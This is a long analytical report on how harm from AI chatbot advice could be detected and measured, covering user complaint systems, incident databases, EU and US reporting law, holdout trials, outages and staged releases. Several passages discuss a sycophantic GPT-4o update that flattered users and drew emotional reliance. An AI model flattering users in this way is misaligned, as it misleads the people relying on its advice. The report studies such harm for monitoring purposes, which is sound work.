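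Publicity can create a signal where there is no fault. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 reports about a model concern stopping a medicine, the same 0.5% as for other models. A newspaper then runs a story about the model and medicines, and 30 readers report conversations they had months ago. The ratio rises from 1 to 3.9, almost the same as in the original example. General publicity about the model would have raised the ratio less, because it would have increased other complaints too. Several people may also report the same screenshot. Duplicate reports are already a large problem in drug-safety surveillance, and in 2025 the European Medicines Agency assessed more than 200,000 pairs of possible duplicates.

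A medicine's active ingredient stays the same for years while reports accumulate, but a company may change its model every few weeks. Suppose the 2,000 reports about the model are split evenly across ten versions, and only one version has the fault. If 2% of the reports about that version and 0.5% of those about the others concern stopping a medicine, the ratio for all ten versions together is only 1.3.

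Analysing the faulty version separately restores the ratio to about 4, but it leaves only about four relevant reports. With so few reports, the version would fail to meet the criteria of Evans and colleagues 43% of the time by chance. Many of the reports would probably arrive after the company had replaced the faulty version. A late signal is still useful if the next version has the same fault or the company can warn the people who received the advice. But separate analysis is possible only if the reports identify the version, which users often can't see.

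Investigators would also need a way to sort the reports. Drug-safety databases use a standard dictionary of medical terms, MedDRA, and the European Medicines Agency recommends searching at the dictionary's second most detailed level. Nobody has a comparable dictionary of question types. If a sycophantic model drew 100 complaints and staff sorted them into 50 subjects with two complaints each, no subject would reach the minimum of three reports.

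Once a signal appears, finding the cause is difficult without a comparable group of people who didn't use the model. But retesting is easier than with medicines. Doctors can seldom give a patient a suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns, whereas an investigator with a copy of the conversation can repeat the question a hundred times, as long as the company still has the same version of the model.

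## Collecting reports about AI assistants: proposals, databases and legal duties

An investigator can retest a complaint about a chatbot only if somebody has collected it. But no widely used public system yet collects complaints about an AI model and searches them for patterns, as regulators do for medicines. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai and colleagues describe how such a system could work.

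### From single complaints to a pattern

Their proposal has three components. People affected by an AI system report specific bad experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive to learn how the system behaves. Certain patterns lead to action, such as restoring an earlier version of the model. Users' relatives could also report, and they may notice harm that the user doesn't.

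A reporting system's strengths and weaknesses depend on who runs it. A company that collects reports about its own model knows when it released each version and can fix the fault, but it can also ignore or withhold the findings. A hospital that uses a company's model can warn its staff and ask for a repair. A government agency or charity can apply legal or public pressure, but it can't change the model. It also knows little beyond what the reports contain, so it can't easily tell whether an error reaches everyone or only a few people. Many outside audits also depend on foundation grants and end when the funding runs out.

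Two well-known collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, consist mainly of news stories and cover any kind of AI. One entry, for example, concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software. Entries like this describe what an organisation did with a system, so counting them gives little information about how one model answers questions.

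Bug bounties, in which companies pay people who find faults, do concern a specific system. But the company usually handles each report separately and doesn't ask how many other people have had the same problem. That may be enough for a wrong fact about a medicine, since staff who can reproduce the error from one report can correct the answer for everybody. A fault like sycophancy is harder to recognise from one conversation, because a single flattering answer could be an accident.

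A large database doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for patterns. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks and other financial companies, which must respond to each one. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that resulted from such trends. By contrast, US health agencies continually search their vaccine reports for patterns.

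Finding a pattern in user reports doesn't guarantee that the company will fix the problem. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to use a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who didn't speak English had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

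A group could also flood a reporting system with false complaints. The sequential test for reports described earlier limits false alarms caused by chance, but it can't detect dishonest complaints.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

People already complain about chatbots on social media, so researchers can try the idea on informal reports. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025.

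Software found 128 recurring themes in the posts without a preset list of subjects, and the researchers discarded 42 that were too general, too rare or about matters such as image generation. A language model then labelled the posts that fitted each remaining theme. The researchers tracked each theme's share of daily posts and fitted a line to it that could bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases.

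Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support grew from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began rising faster on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Only 364 posts belong to both themes, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship.

The researchers replayed the posts in date order to see how early anyone could have noticed. They used a sequential test to check whether posts about therapy had become at least 5% more common than before, with the chance of a false alarm set at 10%. The earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after the release of GPT-4o and six months before OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

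The alert would probably not have been the first warning. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had already mentioned users who seemed to be forming a connection with the model. The researchers also picked the therapy theme by hand, knowing it had become important. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and it is unclear whether anyone would have considered that a problem. The themes also have to be up to date. When the researchers used themes the software had found in the first 16 weeks of posts, the test never raised an alert about therapy.

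The posts showed that use of ChatGPT was growing, not that its answers had become worse. Of the posts about therapy alone, 20% also told a personal story about ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The alert therefore indicated exposure, and OpenAI could have used it to decide where to look for errors, but somebody would still have had to check the answers.

Forum posts can't show how common a use is, because people post about what seems new or stirs strong feelings. In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the posts complaining about it involved emotional engagement, although OpenAI had classified only about 2% of ChatGPT messages that way. Reddit's users are also younger, more educated and more often male than the general population. The posts don't prove that GPT-4o caused the rise either, because OpenAI introduced other features in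 the same months, including memory of past conversations.

The small number of posts is another limit. The forum had a median of 107 posts a day, and posts about therapy averaged two a day over the three years. These were enough to detect a slow change in how people use ChatGPT, but an error about two particular medicines might never appear in them.

### Why a rising count can mislead

News-based databases contain thousands of incidents, and the monthly totals have risen steeply. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that such a total combines three things, which we can write as

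recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that somebody records

If chatbot use triples in a year, harm per use falls by half, and journalists become twice as likely to cover a case, the number of recorded incidents triples (3 × 0.5 × 2), even though each conversation has become safer and total harm has risen by only half. The count would also triple if use and coverage stayed the same and the model became three times as dangerous. Someone with only the database could not distinguish the two cases.

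Mengesha and colleagues' remedy begins with a precise monitoring question, which states who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods and compares their growth:

- Escalating: harm per use is rising, and exposure is not falling.
- Mitigating: exposure is rising, but harm per use is not.
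- Concentrating: exposure is falling, but harm per use is not.
- Receding: harm per use is falling, and exposure is not rising.

If the evidence is too weak to identify both trends, the answer is "unclassifiable". Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't disclose their attempts.

### The self-harm case study

Their main example concerns US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages either one or fails to discourage it.

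| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful answer (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm grew more slowly than exposure, so the classification is "mitigating", even though the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. A simulation that allowed for uncertainty in the four estimates gave "mitigating" a probability of 59%, "escalating" 10% and "unclassifiable" 32%.

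No source gives a direct count of these conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, a number that grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied it by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then multiplied the result by the approximate share of undesirable answers in OpenAI's evaluations, which was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

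Those evaluations used especially difficult conversations, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are probably too high. The calculation also takes the improvement entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models and applies it to every other company's chatbot. The result could be wrong for a competitor whose model didn't improve or whose users are more vulnerable. Teenagers who use companion chatbots are a likely exception, and Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing them separately.

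The news-based databases contributed very little. Excluding duplicates and general articles, the OECD's monitor contained one individual case from 2024 and three reports of individual cases from 2025. In the AI Incident Database, software found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, and estimated that those twelve involved between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of that range came from two entries, one of which was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

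Comparing two periods removes any bias that stays constant, such as a database that always misses nine cases in ten. But it can hide a short-lived fault, because the method treats a change of less than about 5% as no change. If harm per conversation had doubled during the five days of the sycophantic GPT-4o update and stayed normal for the rest of 2025, the rate for the whole year would have risen by only 1.4%. The method would have detected a change only if harm per conversation had risen almost fivefold during those five days. Weekly comparisons would solve this, but only companies have weekly data.

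### Six phases, tested on self-driving cars

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a different idea from epidemiology, which is to classify a situation into phases and match measures to each one. Governments did this during the COVID-19 pandemic because they often had to act on incomplete case counts. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI incident: no evidenced occurrence; rare occurrence; rapid expansion without effective controls; endemic and unmitigated; endemic and mitigated; and rare and mitigated. A rare harm might call only for early-warning monitoring, while an endemic one could justify audits.

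Self-driving cars offer an unusually good test, because California requires companies testing them to report any collision within ten days and to report their mileage each year. Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to each month from January 2019 to February 2025, first using the news-based AI Incident Database and then the mandatory reports. If the database were a reliable substitute for the mandatory reports, the two sets of phases would largely agree.

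The news-based data and the mandatory reports agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The chance-adjusted score, calculated as for pairs of models, was 0.06. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, or at most 0.20 after allowing for delays in news coverage. The news-based data showed no incidents in 54% of months, while the mandatory reports showed incidents every month. Part of the mismatch arises because journalists seldom cover minor incidents such as a scraped bumper. Small errors in advice are even less newsworthy, so a news-based database would probably be at least as poor a guide to them.

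With the mileage reports, researchers can also calculate incidents per mile. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the news-based data was roughly flat, while the rate per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues infer that the incidents stem from growing use rather than declining safety. That is plausible, but chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time.

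They conclude that software can't determine the phase by itself and that experts should interpret the data. To illustrate, they read the incident reports themselves, without an independent panel, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so risk depends mainly on the number of miles driven. The same assumption would be unsafe for advice, because an AI company can make the same number of conversations riskier overnight, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

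The phases also leave room for disagreement. In a second case study, on deepfakes, the rules classified the period since March 2022 as endemic and mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues changed "mitigated" to "unmitigated" because they found no evidence that any measure had reduced the problem structurally. They may well be right, but the two labels would lead a government to different policies.

Some newer methods estimate risk continually instead of comparing periods. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a model that updates its estimate after each interaction and divides the risk among a system's data, hardware and algorithms. Banerjee and Raju support the model with proofs and an illustrative example, so its value for real advice is unknown. Their review also describes prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many computer-generated labels with a few known to be correct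 and limits the chance of a false alarm. People could then have fewer conversations to read, though this method too requires a definition of the harm.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Most small errors don't appear in voluntary reports or news stories, so it matters what companies must report by law. The table shows how the main rules would apply to one wrong answer that causes minor harm to many people.

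| Rule | Who it covers | Status | Would many minor harms count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | In force | Probably not as a serious incident |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Main high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not as a serious incident |
| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | In force | No |
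| New York's RAISE Act | A few frontier developers | Starts in 2027 | No |
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT's search function, and possibly its chat function | Additional duties start by January 2027 | Possibly as a systemic risk, but without an incident report |

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025, and penalties for these providers took effect in August 2026. According to Your AI Reference, a website that summarises AI rules, this year's amendments left the core duties unchanged.

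Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components of other regulated products. Article 73 is in a separate chapter, so its own date may not have moved, but it has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, so a general chatbot may fall outside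 the category even if millions of people ask it about medicines.

OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the draft definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The list has no rule for adding up small harms.

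In the earlier example of the two medicines, 22,500 people a week made a wrong decision and 225 of them had a serious reaction. Each reaction could count as a serious incident, provided the company learned of it and could connect it to the chatbot. The other 22,275 wrong decisions would probably not count. If a model gave a million people wrong tax advice that cost each of them €50, no single loss would be serious, and it is unclear whether the total of €50 million would be. Wrong information about a voting deadline might count as a violation of fundamental rights, even if each person lost only one vote.

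Even when companies report serious incidents, a pattern may go unnoticed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports under Articles 55 and 73 go to different authorities, and that nobody is required to combine or publish them. Reports about the same wrong answer could therefore lead to many separate investigations.

The EU also requires companies to look for problems themselves. Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, and Measure 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a similar requirement for models with systemic risk. A company could use this monitoring to find a shared error that harms many people slightly. But neither text specifies how to analyse the data, so two companies could comply and still produce results that aren't comparable.

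The two US state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and they don't require the reports to be published. A sycophantic update or a wrong answer about a medicine would normally fall outside all three categories. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

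California's rules for self-driving cars are a better example. They require companies to report all collisions, regardless of severity, along with the miles driven. An equivalent rule for advice models, which none of these AI laws includes, would require companies to report confirmed errors by question type, along with the number of conversations in which each error occurred.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to dealing with widespread minor harm, because it concerns a service's effects on society. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and to users' physical and mental well-being. It won't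 have to report each wrong answer, but an error that misled a large part of the public could belong in its risk assessment.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that many conversations involve no web search. They argue that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. This matters for advice because a model can give the same wrong answer about a medicine without searching the web.

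The designation also requires independent audits and lets approved researchers request data on systemic risks. Other researchers gain a right only to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which excludes private conversations.

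## Separating the model's effect from everything else

A company's internal data can show what its chatbot told people. To find out whether the advice harmed them, researchers also need to know how many people acted on it and what would have happened to them without it.

### How often people act on advice

The 75% uptake figure used so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute's trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, which randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups discussed personal problems with GPT-4o, and the ninth discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 75.6% of people in the other eight groups.

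The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies, so the gap of 16 percentage points compares two kinds of advice. It doesn't show how many people did something they would not have done anyway. The harm formula needs that number:

added uptake = share who do it after the advice − share who would do it without the advice

If 75% of people stop taking a medicine after a chatbot tells them to, and 15% would have stopped anyway, the added uptake is 60 percentage points. A trial could measure added uptake by randomly recommending one of two acceptable options, such as swimming or cycling, to each person and counting how many in each group took up each activity.

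High stakes did not make people much more cautious. More than 60% followed advice that an AI grader had rated as high-stakes, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe followed the advice they received. An exploratory analysis linked flattery to higher uptake, though a broader measure of sycophancy showed no clear link. The trial provides little evidence about harmful advice, because software screened the answers and replaced the potentially harmful ones. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful answer.

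A correct answer may not help the person who receives it, so a model's score on test questions can be far from the rate at which its users reach the right conclusion. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) tested 1,298 people on medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or, in the control group, any source they liked. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group.

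Companies can run such trials inside a working product. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) invited 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App and compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the assistant were more likely to feel prepared than those who used the chatbot. But they answered the survey right after the chat, so the results don't show what they did at the appointment.

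*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants rarely adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. Rejecting poorly argued advice offers limited protection against a wrong answer that sounds well argued.

Studies of financial advice often calculate what would happen if people followed it, without measuring whether they do. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following the advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending recommended in standard economic models. In simulations described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, while about 40% of the real people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000. That difference does not measure the effect of the advice, because the simulated users always followed it and the real people might not.

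### When everyone is exposed

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described an extreme version of the comparison problem in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). If everyone smoked, people with lung cancer would be no more likely to smoke than people without it. Researchers would find only that some people were more susceptible than others, and would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

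Early researchers on smoking faced a milder form of this problem. *Modelling morbidity for neglected tropical diseases* gives the high share of smokers as one reason the link to cancer was hard to prove in the 1950s. The few non-smokers were very informative. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) cites a US study in which 1.3% of men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of other male hospital patients of similar age. From these figures, the odds of having lung cancer were about 13 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers.

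Without non-smokers, researchers could only have compared people who smoked different amounts. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* reproduces Doll and Hill's figures for male smokers. Among the heaviest smokers, 32 patients had lung cancer and 13 had other diseases. Among the lightest, 33 had lung cancer and 55 had other diseases. The odds of lung cancer were therefore about four times as high for the heaviest smokers. If everyone had smoked the same amount, this comparison would have been impossible too.

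Only 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, which leaves many non-users for comparison. But users and non-users probably differ in age, income and health, and a simple comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the advice. Non-users can also get the same wrong answer second-hand, from a relative or a web page. Comparing heavy users with light users has a similar problem, because some people may ask many health questions because they are ill.

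### A randomised holdout group

A company can compare two versions of a model fairly by choosing at random who stays on the old one. The two groups then differ only by chance, apart from the version they use. OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update this way, but the test measured whether people liked the answers and came back.

Measuring harm is harder because most users never ask the question the model gets wrong. In the earlier example of the two medicines, 30,000 of 300 million health users ask the question in a week, and the wrong answer causes 225 serious reactions. Suppose a new version gives that wrong answer, and the company leaves 10% of users on the old version, which gets it right. Suppose also that everyone with a serious reaction goes to hospital, and that 1% of all users go to hospital within a month for other reasons.

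| Who is compared | People in holdout group | Hospital admissions in holdout group | Admissions among the same number of people on the new version | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All health users | 30 million | 300,000 | about 300,020 | about 5%, the false-alarm rate |
| People who asked about the two medicines | 3,000 | 30 | about 53 | about 90% |

Among all health users, chance alone changes the number of admissions by several hundred, so nobody would notice 20 more. The comparison works only when limited to people who asked the question, and it is still fair because they asked before they saw the answer. But somebody must already suspect that type of question and be able to link conversations to hospital records.

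The comparison also fails if the old version has the same fault. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was sycophantic too, so a holdout group using it would have shown only how much worse the update was.

People in the holdout group can also ask another company's chatbot. If 30% of them get the same wrong answer there and act on it as readily as everyone else, the measured effect shrinks by 30%. Researchers who know that share can correct for it by dividing the measured effect by 0.7.

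A holdout group is least useful when the harm spreads to people who never received the advice. If users on the new version withdraw their savings and the bank fails, users on the old version lose money too. The two groups then look alike, even though the advice caused the whole loss.

### Staggered releases and bans

Companies use staged releases mainly to limit damage, but releasing a model in one place before another also creates a temporary comparison. Researchers can then calculate

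effect = change where people have the new version − change where they don't have it yet

If weekly calls to a medicines helpline rise from 100 to 130 in the first region and from 100 to 110 in the second, the estimated effect of the release is 20 extra calls a week. This assumes that calls would have risen equally in both regions without the release. A local flu outbreak would break that assumption, and so would releasing the model first to paying customers, whose habits may change differently from other users'. The number of regions matters more than the number of users, because everyone in a region is exposed to the same local events.

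Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was the reverse of a staggered release, because one country lost access while others kept it. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues) compares Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same firms. During the ban, the Italian analysts used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign ones. Because both groups covered the same firms, news about a firm can't easily explain the difference, but something else that affected only analysts in Italy could.

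### Changes between versions

When a company replaces a model for everyone at once, researchers can only compare the periods before and after. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the earlier period and checks whether later results depart from it. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, did this with 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI companions. They used the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as the break and tracked the posts' mood and topics each day.

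The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the new version. But a release also brings news coverage and new features, which can change what people do or write. The forum data include the highest-scoring posts as well as the newest ones, so if members upvoted complaints about GPT-5, the sample would make the reaction look stronger than it was.

A better test is possible when the company soon withdraws the faulty version. Harm should rise after the release and fall after the withdrawal, and few other causes would match both dates. But a short-lived fault may cause too little harm to measure. A helpline that normally receives 200 calls a day would receive about 1,000 over five days, and chance alone could bring that total to about 1,060. A five-day fault like the one in April 2025 would therefore have to raise calls by more than 6% to stand out. The two dates would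 also be little help if people fell ill weeks after taking the advice.

### Service outages

An outage takes the model away from everyone for a while, so researchers can compare those hours with the same hours on other days. They assume the outage is unrelated to what they are measuring. Most studies of this kind concern share trading, where every transaction is recorded.

In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) examined 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours and lasted about 101 minutes on average. For each stock, the study compared every five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading volume among retail investors, who invest their own money, was 5.6% lower during outages.

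Stocks also moved together less when ChatGPT was down. The strongest common pattern in their prices explained 11.4% of the variation during outages and 17.0% at other times. Volatility shared by the whole market fell by 27.5%, while volatility specific to single firms fell by 12.1%. We would expect this if a shared adviser normally makes people's trading errors more alike.

The sample contains 1.56 million observations, but they come from only 21 outages, so the estimates are less certain than the sample size suggests. A placebo test treated each outage as if it had happened a day earlier. Trading was lower on those days too, though the difference was not statistically significant. The data also don't include what anyone asked ChatGPT.

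Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, had already found a similar drop in trading. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the drop at roughly 6% over eight outages between February and August 2023. Cheng, Lin and Zhao concluded that trading with ChatGPT makes share prices more informative in the long run, whereas the later study attributes much of that trading to overreaction. An outage can show that people rely on a model, but we need further evidence to tell whether relying on it leaves them better or worse off.

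Even-Tov and colleagues, whom He cites, found that Italy's ChatGPT ban made investors' holdings more correlated and their portfolios more volatile. This seems to contradict the finding that ChatGPT makes trading more alike. The two results may both be right, because the finding about trading concerns prices over a couple of hours, while Even-Tov and colleagues looked at what people held during a longer ban. Without ChatGPT, investors may trade less alike from minute to minute and still choose a less varied set of shares.

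Studying outages also misses the influence of earlier advice. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, combined a registry of 5,868 AI outages with records of automated cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was at 66% two days later and had recovered by the third day. Meanwhile, programs already in use carried out arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences, at 99% of the usual rate. Similarly, someone a chatbot has persuaded to stop taking a medicine does not start again because the chatbot is down. Someone whose question can wait may also ask it when the service returns.

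The timing of outages isn't always random. Among the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry, 19% came from too much demand. If a news event overloads the chatbot and also sends people to the stock market, trading during the outage will be unusual for reasons unrelated to the missing advice. About 95% of the companies' reports give no cause, so researchers often can't check whether demand caused an outage.

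When people switch to another chatbot during an outage, the measured effect is smaller. Switching was harder on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Simultaneous outages give a stronger comparison, as long as their cause didn't also disrupt other services people use.

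### Wrong answers that leave a trace

Researchers can sometimes trace a very unusual mistake to its source even if everyone uses the same model. Suppose a chatbot tells people that a tax allowance is €1,385 when it is really €1,240. In an ordinary year, five tax returns contain the wrong figure, and this year 505 do. About 500 people probably used the wrong figure because of the chatbot. If conversation records show that 2,000 people received that answer, that is about 25% of them.

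This tracer method compares how often people make a particular mistake with how often they would otherwise make it, so it needs no group of non-users. It could also work for an odd dose in calls to a poison centre or an unusual treatment in insurance claims. The method assumes that people rarely make the mistake on their own and do not pick it up from another source. If the chatbot copied the false allowance from a popular website, some of the 500 may have read it there. If other companies' models give the same answer, the count measures their combined effect.

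There seem to be no published tracer studies of filings, claims or poison-centre calls. The nearest example again concerns share trading. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research comparing people's trades with AI sentiment, the positive or negative rating that AI gives a stock. Retail investors' trades began to match AI sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and the match weakened during outages.

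The outages are important because trades can match AI ratings for reasons other than the AI's influence. CUHK Business School quotes a researcher who warns that generative AI "aggregates and echoes existing market sentiment". Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, made trades that matched AI sentiment before ChatGPT existed. The WashU researchers take this as a sign that short sellers already had AI tools, but the short sellers may have reached the same conclusions without AI.

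Most bad advice is less distinctive than a wrong tax figure. In simulations described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the chatbot mentioned keeping money easily accessible in 83% of its answers, although only 6% of users had raised the subject. A bank could look for a rise in savings accounts, but human advisers recommend those too, so a rise might not be due to the chatbot. Omissions, which were most of the severe errors in the NOHARM medical test, leave no trace.

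### Did ChatGPT influence forecasters?

Spiro, who studied the correlation between models' forecasting errors, also tested whether people had adopted the models' forecasts. The test used 179 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

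Forecasts tend to improve as news arrives, and the models' forecasts often point in the right direction too. People could therefore move toward the models' forecasts without ever consulting a model. To separate the two influences, Spiro fitted this equation:

change in forecast = constant + β₁(outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂(models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. β₁ measures movement toward the truth, and β₂ measures any remaining movement toward the models' forecasts. Before adjusting for movement toward the truth, the community's changes correlated with the direction of the models' forecasts at 0.20, which chance would rarely produce. After the adjustment, β₁ was 0.061 and clearly above zero, while β₂ was 0.023, with a 95% range from −0.027 to 0.073.

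If the community's forecast was 40% and the models' was 70%, a β₂ of 0.023 would raise the community's forecast by 0.7 percentage points, and the top of the range would raise it by 2.2. The result is therefore evidence against a large pull, such as one that moved forecasts a quarter of the way toward the models, but it can't rule out a small one. A study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.023 about 77% of the time (23% power).

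Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would detect an effect of that size with 80% power. But the standard error of 0.025 implies that 80% power would take about 1,300 questions, and that 500 would give only about 46%.

Even the limit of 7% of the gap between the two forecasts applies only to the community as a whole. If Metaculus published a simple average, the limit would mean that no more than about 7% of forecasters had copied the models exactly. But Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, which may hardly move when a minority copies. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy, since their average squared error was about half that of the best model. People who know less about a subject may rely on a chatbot much more.

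The second reading came about two months after the launch, so the study is weak evidence of how people use chatbots in 2026. None of the three models Spiro used was available in February 2023, so someone who copied ChatGPT's answer that month could have moved away from what these later models would predict.

In another study, Spiro looked for signs that people had started copying the models' errors. The models overestimated the chance of "yes" more in some subjects than in others, so copying should have made human errors more like this pattern. Instead, the correlation between human and model errors across five subjects fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch to −0.28 afterwards.

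Five subjects are too few to establish a decline, and one of them had only six questions from the later period. Shuffling the data showed that chance could easily produce the change. The calculation may also inflate the earlier period's correlation, because most of the questions behind the models' pattern seem to come from before the launch. The earlier human errors therefore share more outcomes with that pattern, and shared outcomes raise the correlation, as they did between models.

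Spiro suggests that the models learned people's existing biases from their training data. On technology questions before the launch, people overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25.0 percentage points on average, and the models overestimated it by 24.9. A bias that people already had can't serve as a tracer, because finding it in their later decisions doesn't show that it came from a model.

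## Limiting the damage before the error is found

Investigators can take months to find an error, and people keep getting the wrong answer in the meantime. The total harm depends on how long this lasts:

people harmed = people harmed per day × (days until the alarm + days until the repair)

Suppose a new version of a model gives a wrong answer that harms 20,000 people a day once everyone uses that version. One in 1,000 of those harmed reports it, and it takes 61 reports to trigger an alarm, as in the replay of the myocarditis reports. The repair takes a week. The table compares a full release with a release to 1% of users. In the last column, the company also looks for harm itself and learns of one harmed person in ten.

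| | Full release | 1% release | 1% release with active follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed per day | 20,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Days until the alarm | 3 | 305 | 3 |
| People harmed before the alarm | 61,000 | 61,000 | 610 |
| People harmed during the repair | 140,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Total | 201,000 | 62,400 | 2,010 |

### Releasing a new version in stages

A smaller release harms fewer people each day but takes proportionally longer to produce 61 reports. The size of the release therefore has no effect on the harm before the alarm:

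people harmed before the alarm = reports needed/share of harmed people who report

A staged release alone reduces only the harm done during the repair, and only if the alarm comes while the release is still small. No company would keep a new version at 1% for 300 days. After a week at 1%, the error would have harmed 1,400 people and produced one or two reports, so the company would probably proceed to full release.

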